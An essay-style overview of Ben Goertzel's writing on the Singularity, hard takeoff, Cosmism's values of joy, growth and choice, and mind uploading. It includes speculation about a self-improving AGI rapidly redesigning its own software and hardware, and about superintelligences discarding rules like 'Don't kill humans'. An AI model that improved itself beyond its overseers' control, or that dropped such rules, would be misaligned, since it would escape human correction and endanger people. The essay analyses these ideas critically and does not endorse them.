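# Ben Goertzel's blog writing on the Singularity, Cosmism and transhumanist futures

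## The blog, the Singularity and Goertzel's view of Kurzweil

Ben Goertzel is a researcher and entrepreneur who has spent most of his working life trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across domains at roughly human level or above. He trained as a mathematician and ran an AI company called Webmind in the late 1990s, then Novamente, whose code became the starting point for the open-source AGI project OpenCog in 2008. By May 2021, according to his curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021), he was chief executive of SingularityNET, which works on decentralized AI. He also chaired the OpenCog Foundation, the AGI Society (which runs the field's annual conference) and Humanity+, an organization of transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond present biological limits.

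On his website, Goertzel writes that he has blogged at The Multiverse According to Ben since 2005. Its subjects vary widely. In *A General Theory of the Development of Forms*, Goertzel (2005) hoped for one theory to cover child development, the growth of organisms and the emergence of physical law. Other posts from that year deal with time travel and superintelligent guinea pigs. In *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?*, Goertzel (2010) argued that a patchwork of self-governing city-states would be close to the best possible society, provided land and resources were plentiful enough.

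When Goertzel launched a second, more magazine-like site in November 2005, he kept the first for personal experience and opinion. Around 2011, in *New goertzel.org site!*, he described the first blog as the place for his "half-baked ideas". He never meant it as a treatise, so it would be unfair to hold him to every line, but some of the dated predictions he posted over the years are specific enough to check.

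A separate blog carried the draft of Goertzel's 2010 book on Cosmism, his practical philosophy for an age of advanced technology. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel (2010) recalls setting out in mid-2009 to write a few pages of notes and ending up with a book. He describes the blog version as a rough and partial draft. Prisco (2010), a fellow transhumanist whose encouragement helped bring the book about, also dates the online text to the summer of 2009. Goertzel's commentary on ChatGPT and its successors is in Eurykosmotron, a Substack newsletter where he was posting by October 2022.

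### The ceiling on intelligence

The Singularity is the expected period when AI improves so fast that it transforms human life beyond prediction. Goertzel came across the idea long before he read Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist often associated with it. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he traced it to *The Prometheus Project*, a 1968 book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg that he found second-hand in about 1973. Feinberg expected machines smarter than people within a few decades, along with molecular manufacturing and a cure for aging, and wanted the United Nations to let everyone vote on what to do with them. Goertzel now describes Feinberg's book as basically Kurzweil's book in a more academic tone.

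Goertzel later found people who shared these interests through the internet. In the late 1990s the main place to discuss them was the Extropy mailing list, named for a supposed opposite of entropy, where members argued about uploading minds into computers, longevity drugs and how to build AGI. Goertzel thought of himself as "sort of an anarcho-socialist" and found the list's right-wing libertarians annoying, but he stayed because there was nowhere else to go.

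The members' split over humanity's future turned out to matter more than the politics. Goertzel told Shapira that most of them imagined somewhat upgraded humans still being in charge. Perhaps a tenth thought that humans were nowhere near the ceiling of possible intelligence. That minority included Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The split led to a second list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". It was for people who could calmly entertain the thought that a human might compare to a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as an amoeba does to a human.

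Goertzel gives two reasons to think intelligence can exceed the human level. First, physics allows a given quantity of matter and energy to support many orders of magnitude more information processing than a brain does. Second, evolution doesn't produce maxima. Cheetahs, for example, run very fast, but that doesn't mean they run as fast as the laws of physics permit.

This argument seems right, and Shapira, who roughly shares Goertzel's timeline but is more pessimistic about how the Singularity will turn out, accepts it too. It shows that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, but not how quickly it will arrive, since progress could be very slow even with a great deal of room for improvement. Goertzel needs a different argument for the speed, and he takes about half of it from Kurzweil.

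### Kurzweil's curve and where Goertzel leaves it

As Goertzel recounts it to Shapira, Kurzweil made his forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by fitting curves to data on computing power and extending them. He predicted that by 2029 an ordinary desktop or rack-mounted machine would have roughly the capability of a human brain. He assumed that software would catch up with the hardware, so he predicted human-level AI for the same year. The Singularity would come in 2045, when a laptop would be more intelligent than the whole human species.

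Goertzel accepts Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI. In the interview he said it might arrive in 2027 or slip to 2032, but he called Kurzweil's big picture "remarkably accurate". He also argues that Kurzweil didn't need to know in 2005 how hard people would try to build AGI. Investors have long waited for a technology to prove itself in some practical way before investing heavily, he says, so the historical curves already reflected this caution.

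He rejects 2045. A gap of sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity makes sense if the same exponential simply carries on, with people doing the engineering. But once there is a human-level AGI, Goertzel argues, it can do the engineering itself, and the exponent changes. His sequence runs roughly like this:

- The AGI rewrites its own software. Existing software is badly optimized (his example is the Linux stack), so he expects it to use the hardware it already has 10 to 100 times more efficiently.
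- It adjusts existing chip factories to make chips better suited to AGI, which after another year or two yields a further couple of orders of magnitude.
- Somewhere along the way it invents a new kind of hardware altogether.

In Goertzel's account, the system becomes significantly superhuman within six to twelve months of reaching human level, and vastly superhuman one or two years after that. If it reaches human level in 2029, the Singularity would come around 2031, fourteen years before Kurzweil's date. Goertzel's main reason for expecting this to take months instead of a week is that the AGI may be cautious. He thinks a person who could take a soldering iron to their own brain would proceed carefully, and that a well-made AGI might too.

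Such an event is usually called a hard takeoff, or "foom" in slang. It is a very fast jump from human-level AI to superintelligence through self-improvement. Goertzel told Shapira that he had leaned this way from the start and had said so to Kurzweil. He was more hesitant on the blog, where he wrote on October 29, 2010 that a hard takeoff was possible but that he didn't know how to estimate the odds with any confidence. He thought one was very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual.

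These positions are compatible, since in both the jump comes only after human level. Still, going from "can't estimate the odds" to "six to 12 months" is a large gain in confidence. He supports this by citing how good language models have become at mathematics, programming and engineering. That's reasonable evidence, but it comes from systems that he doesn't believe are the core of an AGI.

The argument is also missing a step. Making a mind a hundred times more efficient gives you a hundred copies of it, or one that thinks a hundred times faster. Whether it gives you a mind that is a hundred times smarter, or smarter at all in the relevant sense, is a separate question that Goertzel addresses only briefly. A large enough difference in speed may well amount to a difference in kind, but the whole case for 2031 over 2045 depends on something like that being true.

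The curves don't show the order in which software would acquire human abilities, and Goertzel told Shapira that nobody foresaw it. Shapira asked whether the past decade had vindicated the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods which exploit more computation beat clever hand-built ones. Goertzel accepts a weak form, that scale is necessary, and says that Kurzweil's extrapolation already assumed it. He denies that scale is enough, arguing that a dumb method doesn't become smart when run on a huge machine. As evidence he cites the accidentally released code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which wraps some 600,000 lines of intricate software around the language model.

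Kurzweil's method gives a date for cheap brain-scale computation but no design for the mind that will run on it. Goertzel acknowledges this when he remarks that AGI by scaling up language models and AGI by combining many mechanisms would both fit Kurzweil's scheme. This rather conveniently lets Goertzel count the success of language models as evidence for the date while denying that they are the route to AGI.

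### Ten years, if we really tried

When Goertzel gave dates, they were much earlier than Kurzweil's. In December 2005 he wrote that a small, brilliant team with a good design, such as Novamente's, could reach AGI in three to eight years. The next year he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". According to a sardonic live report on the 2009 Singularity Summit in The New Atlantis, he told the audience that he now had seven years left, but added that it had been ten years "if we really tried". He closed by saying that money and C++ programmers would help.

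In the 2026 interview, Goertzel remembered the title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He gave several talks around then, so both titles may be genuine. The difference would matter a lot to Kurzweil, who puts sixteen years between human-level AGI and the Singularity, but less to Goertzel, who puts one to three years between them.

Goertzel (2010) gave the most concrete version in a post of October 10, 2010, where he asked what rapid progress toward AGI would take. He had been refining a design, CogPrime, since about 1996 and estimated that it was 40% implemented. His first target was an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with a small child's general understanding that could respond sensibly when asked to build something surprising out of blocks. He would then teach and study it, and go further from there.

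Goertzel budgeted for 33 people. Ten would work on the AI, and five each on infrastructure, robotics, a virtual world and support. The other three would be Goertzel, his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager. At $130,000 each, the staff would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office, for a total of $25 million over five years. He thought $10 million might be enough outside the United States, or $35 million if a donor insisted on Silicon Valley.

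Goertzel hedged the schedule (perhaps three years, perhaps seven or eight) and conceded that he could be wrong or even deluding himself, though on reflection he didn't think so. He also complained in the post that Kurzweil's forecast made it harder to raise money. An investor who read that human-level AI was due in 2029 would, he predicted fairly accurately, "probably start worrying about it around 2025".

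None of the early predicted dates proved right. When Shapira raised this with Goertzel and suggested that they hadn't tried hard enough, Goertzel replied, "The species certainly didn't." Serious money arrived only after ChatGPT shocked the people who control it. He says governments and trillion-dollar companies are now really trying.

The New Atlantis recorded the funding condition in 2009, so it wasn't an afterthought, and in 2010 Goertzel was plainly asking for money he didn't have. Because the condition wasn't met, the forecast hasn't been refuted, but it hasn't earned any credit either. There are also a few reasons to doubt that a lack of funding was the only problem.

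One is Webmind, which by Goertzel's account in the same 2010 post had a 45-person AGI research team at some point between 1998 and 2001, more people than the $25 million plan called for. He valued that work partly for what it taught him not to do. He could fairly answer that the design was less mature then, but a team of the right size had already tried once.

Goertzel's claims about hardware are also hard to reconcile. In 2010 he believed he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine that would run on the computers of the day. In 2026 he praised Kurzweil for seeing that AI would approach human level as computing power approached that of the brain. If Kurzweil was right, OpenCog would probably have been far short of the computing power it needed in 2010, however good its design, and $25 million in funding would probably not have put it more than a decade ahead of Kurzweil's curve.

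The countdown is odd because if the ten years depended on people really trying, and nobody was trying, there should still have been ten years left in 2009.

### Language models and the autumn of 2026

In January 2023 Goertzel asked on Eurykosmotron whether ChatGPT was real progress toward human-level AGI and answered "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit". In October 2024 he called OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, a big step but not exactly one toward AGI. In a more recent post, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he announced a "post-LLM, post-scaling AGI moment" and a window of twelve to eighteen months in which the right network of people could deploy the first human-level AGI.

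He gave Shapira four objections to language models. The models are bad at tying their reasoning to observed reality, so they make things up. They are weak at several kinds of memory that a human-like agent needs. They can't learn continually as a brain does, learning and acting at the same time. Developers instead train a model, freeze its internal weights and use the frozen version, because further training tends to overwrite what it already knows ("catastrophic forgetting"). The models also lack creativity, recombining what went into them "in a shallow way". He thinks companies don't fix this last fault because there is plenty of money in automating uncreative work.

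Goertzel's view of language models falls between two others. Critics such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun regard them as a turn away from the path to AGI, while others expect scale and a few additions to be enough to reach it. Goertzel thinks a language model could serve as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that another system, the primary cognitive loop, consults.

He gave GPT-5.5 as his example of a current model, so he was probably speaking before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that on November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had developed it with Anthropic's model Claude over about six weeks. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks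 every step, and the organizations behind Lean certified it the next day. Three days after the release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs that two major classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, differ in difficulty, a question open since 1979.

Part of Goertzel's view still holds up fairly well. He had told Shapira that the key to using language models in mathematics was to connect the model in a loop with a formal verifier, which supplies the grounding the model lacks. VentureBeat credits the same pairing for the November results.

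The claim about creativity holds up much less well. A verifier only checks steps, so somebody or something had to think of the ones in a proof that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years. "Shallow recombination" is no longer a plausible description of what these systems do, at least in mathematics. Goertzel's best reply is that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies, as VentureBeat also stresses, and that the deeper creativity lies there. That may be true, but it's a much narrower claim than the one he made. The proof doesn't affect his point about continual learning, since a frozen model can prove a theorem, but the lack of such learning now looks less like a barrier to impressive work and more like a difference from brains.

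In September 2026, the AGI Society, which Goertzel chaired, considered whether any of this amounts to AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also warns against counting the achievements of different systems together. For instance, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalized and checked it.

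One result in the report bears directly on Goertzel's architecture argument. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that drops an AI into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. So what surrounds the model matters enormously, as Goertzel says. But he also says that bolting such things onto a language model doesn't go far enough, and here a modest bit of bolting on went nearly all the way. (The benchmark's makers caution that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI.)

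Goertzel's 2029 forecast is hard to judge because there is no agreed test for AGI. According to Huang, AGI came three years early and by a route Goertzel had played down, but by Goertzel's own standards, which include continual learning, it may not have arrived yet. Goertzel's prediction about what follows AGI is easier to check. If Huang is right, Goertzel's timetable implies a massive jump in capability by September 2027.

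## Cosmism as A Cosmist Manifesto sets it out

Cosmism is Goertzel's account of how to live before superintelligence arrives, and of what the minds that come afterwards should care about. It doesn't depend on his forecasts of when that will happen. He chose not to call his 2010 book a Singularitarian manifesto because he thought most of it would hold even if technology changed minds and societies gradually.

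Goertzel wrote the blog draft in a few 18-hour days and expanded it over the following months, but the ideas were older. He had written about some of them in *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), a longer work of philosophy. He traces the basic theme to sometime between the ages of six and nine, when he was reading science fiction alongside a textbook on the life of the Buddha and noticed that both were about trying to get past everyday human reality.

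Goertzel dedicated the book to Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-American computer scientist who died the year Goertzel finished it. Turchin was known for his theory of "metasystem transitions", the steps in evolution at which a new level of control emerges over existing systems. The two men worked together around the turn of the century to commercialize one of Turchin's programming techniques. They never explicitly discussed Cosmism, but Goertzel had rarely met anyone "more Cosmist in their attitudes". Because Goertzel deliberately left out academic references, it's hard to say which arguments, if any, he took from Turchin.

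The link to the Russian Cosmists is looser still. Goertzel covers them in a page, quoting Wikipedia on the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who believed that colonizing space would perfect the human race. He says he is "largely ignoring the particulars" of earlier uses of the word. He chose "Cosmism" for lack of a better term, because "transhumanism" put the focus on humanity and "Singularitarianism" committed him to one class of futures. He also mentions his friend Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who used "Cosmist" for people who want to build godlike machines and regard the fate of one species as insignificant beside that of the universe. Goertzel calls this "generally harmonious" with his own usage.

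### Awareness and patterns

Goertzel defines Cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos "in its inner, outer and social aspects". By "practical" he means the philosophy should guide people's actions as well as describe the world. A Cosmist pursues joy, growth and freedom for all beings, keeps trying to understand the universe from various perspectives, and treats every belief as open to revision. Goertzel doesn't think anyone can prove Cosmism correct.

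Goertzel starts from panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has some form of awareness. He borrows the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between raw being and the relationships among things. As raw being, people and rocks are all "sparks of raw awareness", but in their relationships, people host far more complex networks of patterns than rocks do. He therefore sees human reflective consciousness as one special form that a universal awareness takes in complex systems.

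Goertzel argues for this briefly. He points out that most pre-civilized cultures considered it obvious, as do most Buddhist meditators, and he claims that every other view of awareness runs into "complex contradictions". The popularity of a belief isn't much evidence here, and the claim about contradictions is too strong. Panpsychists avoid having to explain how awareness arises from matter that has none, but they must still explain how countless tiny awarenesses add up to the single one a person seems to have. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and Goertzel doesn't address it.

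He also thinks that the universe as a whole is probably aware in some sense. When Goertzel (2010) listed his views in *Some Cosmist Principles* that January, he introduced this one with "As a result", as though it followed from panpsychism. He was right to drop those words from the list in the book, because every player in an orchestra can be awake without the orchestra having a mind of its own. You would also need to show that the universe is one thing in the relevant sense, and Goertzel himself calls "the universe as a whole" an unclear concept. He concludes that people don't need to settle the matter and can just try to connect with minds larger than their own.

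Goertzel relies more on the idea of a pattern, which he defines as a "representation as something simpler". For example, "alternate black and white" is a simpler description of a chessboard than a list of 64 colored squares. Somebody has to judge what counts as simpler, so patterns depend partly on the observer. A mind is the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system, meaning one that an observer can sensibly model as pursuing complex goals in complex environments with limited resources.

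The self is a habitual pattern within the mind that people tend to mistake for the whole mind. It lies partly outside the head, in other people and familiar places, so Goertzel thinks much of his own self would disappear if he spent ten years on a desert island. This view of the self is why he expects a person to survive being uploaded, provided the patterns carry over.

### Joy, growth and choice

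In an earlier draft, Goertzel defined Cosmism as an effort to live "in a positive way". He later decided to specify what "positive" meant, and settled on three values:

- Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, with enough continuity that the old ones develop instead of just vanishing.
- Joy is the feeling of increasing unity or order, an idea he takes from Paulhan, a psychologist who wrote about a century earlier.
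- Choice, which he also calls freedom, is the ability of individual minds to decide things for themselves. A cosmos without individuals could contain joy and growth, but not choice.

Goertzel replaces the usual idea of free will, which he doesn't believe in, with "natural autonomy", a notion from the philosopher Henrik Walter. Roughly, an action is yours if it depends sensitively on what is going on inside you, you can understand why you did it, and you identify with it. He takes compassion to mean valuing joy, growth and choice beyond your own self, so he doesn't list it as a separate value.

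Panpsychism seems to add little to Goertzel's ethics, though it may make a person feel more at home in the universe. He suggests that if everything is a little bit sentient, compassion should extend very widely. But when he discusses eating meat, he considers killing cows, pigs and chickens wrong in itself because they have their own experiences, emotions and wills. He is less worried about fish, and isn't confident that killing one cuts off more joy than picking a carrot. Since panpsychism holds that the carrot is aware too, what separates it from the cow must be the richness of the cow's experience, and someone who thinks panpsychism is nonsense can fully agree with that.

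The three values predate the book. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) introduced them one at a time. (A "Transcension" is a fundamental change in life and mind caused by technology, whether quickly or slowly.) He began with maximizing happiness, but worried that this might produce a "universal orgasm", a single wave of bliss in a universe with no minds or life left. So he added growth, an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns. But a superintelligence devoted only to joy and growth could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones, and he thought humans were "basically begging to be transcended". He then added choice and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. Under this principle, an agent should maximize happiness, growth and choice.

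Reasoning about ethics has to stop at some premise that one simply accepts, so Goertzel didn't claim to derive these values from reason. But he argued that they are "attractors", patterns that many complex systems tend to fall into. Evolution has produced ever more complexity and stronger wills and, if people are capable of more joy than trilobites, more joy as well. This argument is weak, because evolution has also produced parasites and an enormous amount of pain, and the fact that something tends to happen isn't a reason to want more of it. Goertzel partly conceded the point by granting a "quixotic nobility" to ethics that go against nature.

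Goertzel has kept the manifesto's values. His example of a goal for an AI that rewrites itself is a world where all sentient beings experience "copious growth, joy and choice" (Goertzel, 2020).

### Someone who doesn't want to grow

It's often impossible to maximize three things at once. Goertzel had already admitted in a 2002 essay that the values he wanted AGIs to hold would contradict each other in many cases.

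Goertzel's 2004 principle explicitly lets sentient beings choose unhappiness or stagnation. He would let a woman spend the next million years exactly as she is, mildly content and learning nothing, as long as she didn't get in anyone's way.

Suppose some fast-growing minds want the matter and energy that keep her going. Both sides have made a choice, so an appeal to choice doesn't settle the dispute. Goertzel's rule for such cases is to favor the choice that will lead to greater universal happiness and growth, which is almost certainly not hers. He would likewise favor growth over preserving the past in a "full" universe, where every bit of matter is already part of something that somebody treasures.

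Evicting her is itself a large loss of choice, which should count for something, but how much depends on the weights. If taking her resources adds five units of joy and growth and removes three units of choice, she loses her home when all the units count equally but keeps it when choice counts double. Goertzel acknowledges that different weightings lead to different outcomes, but he doesn't give any weights.

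Goertzel also considered a version that puts choice first and brings in joy and growth only when choices conflict. That wouldn't save her, because choices do conflict in her case. He preferred the original anyway, partly because the stricter version would allow every mind in the universe to retire forever into private video games and refuse to grow. So he wants at least some pressure against stagnation even when it harms no one else, which makes choice less central than the word "voluntary" in the name may suggest.

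The book is gentler in tone. Goertzel writes that nobody should force people to become posthuman, but that those who remain human shouldn't be allowed to diminish the joy, growth and choice of others. He says a Cosmist would "obviously" prefer a joyful, free world without humans to a static, depressing, fascist one dominated by them, but he considers it extremely unlikely that anyone will ever face that choice.

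His general advice is to "obsolete the dilemma", which means changing the technology or the perspective so that the hard choice no longer comes up. Lab-grown steaks would do this for the choice between vegetarianism and eating meat, and sufficient abundance would do it for the woman who doesn't want to grow. This is good advice when you can follow it, and people probably follow it too seldom, but it doesn't tell you what to do while the dilemma still exists. Goertzel's own example is whether to send 80% of his income to starving children. He doesn't, and feels some guilt about it, but he is "quite sure" only that technology should make the question go away.

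A Cosmist Manifesto has no procedure for settling conflicts between the values, and Goertzel wants individuals to work out the details in their own way. That is fine among people of roughly equal power, who can argue and compromise. But when one party is vastly more powerful than the other, how it weighs the values decides the outcome.

### Ten convictions and a substitute for religion

Near the front of the book Goertzel prints "Ten Cosmist Convictions". Prisco had posted a first draft to the mailing list of a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and Goertzel edited and extended it. The convictions fall into four groups:

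- **Minds and bodies.** Humans will merge with technology, develop sentient AI and mind uploading, and build virtual worlds that conscious beings can live in.
- **The cosmos.** Humans and their successors will spread to the stars, merge with other species they meet there, learn to engineer spacetime, and steer the evolution of the universe.
- **The promises of religion.** Science will deliver most of them, including raising the dead by "copying them to the future".
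- **Society.** Scarcity will shrink drastically, new ethical systems will spread joy, growth and freedom, and life will become far better to experience.

Prisco explains that "will" expresses intention, not inevitability. That reading suits a goal such as reducing scarcity, but it helps less with resurrection, because the information needed to copy a dead person may no longer exist. Resurrection is also the conviction closest to the Russian Cosmists, since Nikolai Fedorov proposed raising the dead by scientific means in the nineteenth century. Goertzel's short history of the word "Cosmism" doesn't mention Fedorov.

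None of the ten convictions requires panpsychism or any particular view about God, so people with different beliefs can easily share them. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, Cannon (2010) compared them with his own views as a Mormon transhumanist to explore where the two are compatible. Latter-day Saints teach that people can become like God, and Goertzel similarly writes that people may be able to build "gods" and even become them. But Goertzel also expects traditional religion to fade and compares some of its beliefs to delusions, so a believer can accept the ten convictions much more easily than the book as a whole.

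Prisco was the book's most enthusiastic advocate. In *Book Review*, Prisco (2010) credited Goertzel with giving Cosmism "new life and a new twist for the 21st century". In *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism*, Prisco (2015) called the book the Bible of the modern movement. He meant this fairly seriously. In a talk that autumn, *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, Prisco (2015) described a future in which advanced beings resurrect the dead and turn love into a fundamental force of the universe, and he called this vision "essentially equivalent to religion".

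Goertzel insists that Cosmism isn't a religion, but he would like it to offer some of what religions offer, such as practical guidance, a sense of belonging to something larger, and company. His father, who often attended Unitarian services, pointed out how much the manifesto had in common with them, and Goertzel agreed that "Unitarianism plus transhumanism" comes close to describing Cosmism. He predicted that there would never be a large Cosmist church, because Cosmism is too flexible to hold an organization together as well as rigid doctrines do. He hoped instead for a loose confederation whose members would help each other excel, somewhat as people at top universities and athletic academies do.

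He returned to the idea in a November 2010 blog post about the Turing Church, another of Prisco's groups. He described people as caught in psychological "knots", treated science and spirituality as ways out of them, and proposed a Confederation of Cosmists. In the book, Goertzel says that meditation can show people that their minds construct the self. He also thinks that scientists can lose much of their sense of self by joining the collective mind of science. Both experiences give people some distance from a pattern they had taken for their whole self.

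De Garis had predicted that a war over whether to build godlike AI would kill billions. Prisco replied that Cosmists wouldn't start such a war, because education and civilization were gradually making humanity gentler. In *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, Abbott (2012) singled out this faith in progress for criticism and wrote that Prisco's grand dreams inspired "fascination as well as terror".

### Is any belief beyond revision?

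The rule that Cosmists should take nothing as axiomatic is attractive but hard to follow. Psychic phenomena, or "psi", are a decent test of it. Goertzel writes that he was about 50-50 on whether psi was real, then moved to "90-10 in favor" after reading a book on the evidence by the writer Damien Broderick. He expected that within half a century scientists would have a model of how it works.

Later in 2010 he defended the experiments of Daryl Bem, a Cornell psychologist who claimed to have found evidence of precognition. In one, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, before the computer had chosen where to put it. When the picture was erotic, they guessed right about 53% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance. Other psychologists repeated Bem's experiments, some with far more participants, and mostly found no such effect. Many in the field now treat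 the episode as a warning about how easily standard methods can produce a positive result.

Goertzel was right to look at the evidence for psi in 2010, when many people dismissed it without reading it. But openness to revision has to include lowering one's confidence as well as raising it, and the failed replications should have greatly reduced his 90% estimate. In 2015 he and Broderick published a collection of papers titled *Evidence for Psi*.

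His theory of patterns may be part of the problem. Goertzel discusses people who take the drug DMT and become convinced that they have met alien beings. Most others find hallucination the simplest explanation, while those who had the experience find it simpler to believe that the beings are real. He concludes that what seems simple depends on what a mind has already experienced. This is probably true as psychology, but it's nearly useless as a guide to changing your mind, because anyone can say that the strange hypothesis is the simpler one given their own experience.

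He is more consistent about Cosmism itself. He warns readers that he may not agree with all of it in a decade, "or maybe even a month". He writes that it may well look about as silly as every other "legacy human" philosophy once minds become advanced enough. He doubts he will mourn it, as long as it has helped people through the transition.

In 2004, Goertzel thought an abstract principle like Voluntary Joyous Growth could survive an AI repeatedly rewriting itself, but a specific rule like "Don't kill humans" probably wouldn't. Both expectations could turn out to be right if the new minds keep the values and discard the philosophy around them. But they might also find joy, growth and choice silly, and a Cosmist who takes nothing as axiomatic would have trouble explaining why they were wrong.

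## Mind uploading, longer lives and merging with AI

On his blog in October 2010, Goertzel wrote that he would like to "become a transhuman superbeing" and would like everyone else to have the chance too. He imagines doing this by uploading minds into computers, curing aging, and joining brains to machines and to each other. Of these, uploading depends most on his view that a mind is a set of patterns. If that view is wrong, an upload may be only a good likeness of the person.

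### Copying a brain or rebuilding a person

Goertzel (2007) described two ways to put a person in a computer. One is to scan the brain and copy the data into the computer. The other is to gather everything the person wrote, along with recordings of their speech and films of their behavior, and build a program that displays the same properties.

Uploading a mind would require an extraordinarily detailed scan and knowledge of which details matter. In an interview with Dambrot (2011), *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, Goertzel explained why existing brain simulations fell short. The Blue Brain project had simulated a cortical column, a small cylinder of neurons from the brain's outer layer. A true upload would give exactly the same output as the real column for the same input, but the Blue Brain simulation matched it only statistically. Goertzel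 compared it to a simulation of his speech that had the right acoustic properties but left out what he was saying. IBM's "cat brain" had about the right size and number of connections, but the connections were random.

Goertzel still expected uploading to arrive within a few decades, or "at worst during this century". He writes in A Cosmist Manifesto that if digital computers can't emulate a brain, people can build another kind, such as a quantum computer. He admits that copying a mind out of a brain might be physically impossible, but thinks this is extremely unlikely.

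Rebuilding a person from records would not require a scanner. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt runs two projects, CyBeRev and LifeNaut, that store "mindfiles", collections of personal data for future software to turn into a mind. In a September 18, 2010 talk on the idea, reported by the transhumanist think tank IEET, she argued that people greatly overestimate how much copying a mind depends on copying the brain's structure.

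Ten days later Goertzel posted "Mind Uploading via Gmail", a statement he had copied from Prisco with one small change. It reads like a will. His account held more than 20 gigabytes of data, and he assumed that by 2060 it would hold hundreds or thousands of terabytes. He also assumed that in 2060:

- The data of everyone who has used Gmail since 2004 will still be available.
- AI will be able to reconstruct people from their accounts and other information, accurately enough to upload them.
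- The technology to crack Gmail passwords will exist, but using it without the consent of the owners or their heirs will be illegal.
- Many of the users of 2010, including Goertzel, will be dead and unable to consent.

If all this is right, Goertzel gives Google "and/or other parties" permission to read everything in the account and use it to reconstruct him. He encourages readers to give the same permission publicly, because the reconstructions would become more accurate as more people did so.

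The assumption that the data will survive already looks doubtful. Since late 2023 Google's policy has allowed it to delete personal accounts that nobody has used for two years, so it could easily delete a dead person's mail decades before 2060. Cracking the password may be unnecessary, since Google can read the mail it stores. Consent is the harder problem, because Goertzel acknowledges that his account contains private information about the people he wrote to, and he can't consent on their behalf. He also sets no limit on who may reconstruct him, how many of him they may make, or what they may do with the results.

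The assumption about software looks less outlandish than it did in 2010, now that language models can imitate a person's writing. But such imitation also makes it harder to recognize a successful upload. Goertzel's complaint about Blue Brain applies here too, because a program could reproduce the statistics of his emails and still lack most of what was going on in his head when he wrote them. In the Manifesto he guesses that such a "weak upload" could capture the essence of a person, but says nobody knows enough to be sure.

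People who expect to die before uploading is possible could also have their brains preserved and uploaded later, an option Hayworth (2010) argued for in *Killed by bad philosophy*. A well-preserved brain might keep a great deal about a person that their emails leave out.

### Would the upload be you?

Goertzel (2002), in *Liberating Minds from Brains*, pointed out that you are still you if you lose an arm, or if a surgeon removes a tumor and a chunk of your brain with it, though in that case you are perhaps a little different. In the Manifesto he goes further, saying that an uploaded version of a man called Bob Jones would be the same mind as Bob in the sense that Bob at 4:15 is the same mind as Bob at 4:14. The patterns that make up Bob's mind would be present in both Bob and the upload.

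The standard objection to uploading is that an upload is only a copy. If the scan leaves Bob unharmed, the man and the upload both remember being Bob. But if the man stubs his toe, the upload feels nothing, so they can't be one person. And if a doctor offers to kill the man painlessly, arguing that Bob lives on in the computer, the man has good reason to refuse. A critic in The New Atlantis compares the hope of "migrating" a mind to migrating a file between computers. The comparison doesn't help the case for uploading, because migrating a file usually means writing a copy on the new machine and deleting the original.

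Goertzel doesn't mind having two Bobs. He writes that a single stream of awareness could diverge into several, and asks, "And why not?" This is consistent, since both could be continuations of the earlier Bob without being each other. But there was only one candidate at 4:15 and now there are two, so being "the same mind" no longer guarantees what Bob probably cared about, and it gives the man in the chair no reason to feel better about dying.

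Goertzel adds that from the point of view of raw experience, it is "all one big, small moment" anyway. If that's true, it is equally true of Bob and his neighbor, so it can't show that the upload is Bob.

His better answer is gradual uploading, in which a digital simulation takes over from the brain one neuron at a time. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) likewise distinguishes replacing parts of the brain over time from scanning it and loading the result into a computer. Gradual replacement never creates a second Bob, and it passes Goertzel's test for survival, which is that a mind should feel its self continuing while the "mind-stuff" underneath changes smoothly.

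The Gmail plan doesn't clearly meet Goertzel's own standard. He writes that a weak upload replaces the old patterns with new, highly similar ones, and calls it an "inferior form of uploading". By that standard, the person who woke up in 2060 would be more like a successor to Goertzel than Goertzel himself. He might reasonably want a successor anyway, as people want their children or their books to outlast them.

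Goertzel thinks the mind emerges from the body as well as the brain, so a human mind uploaded to a desktop computer might quickly drift into something nonhuman. He suggests giving it a body that feels like a human one but decays more slowly. The title of his 2009 blog draft, *Uploading (It's A No-Brainer)*, is a pun and doesn't reflect these complications.

### Death as a problem to solve

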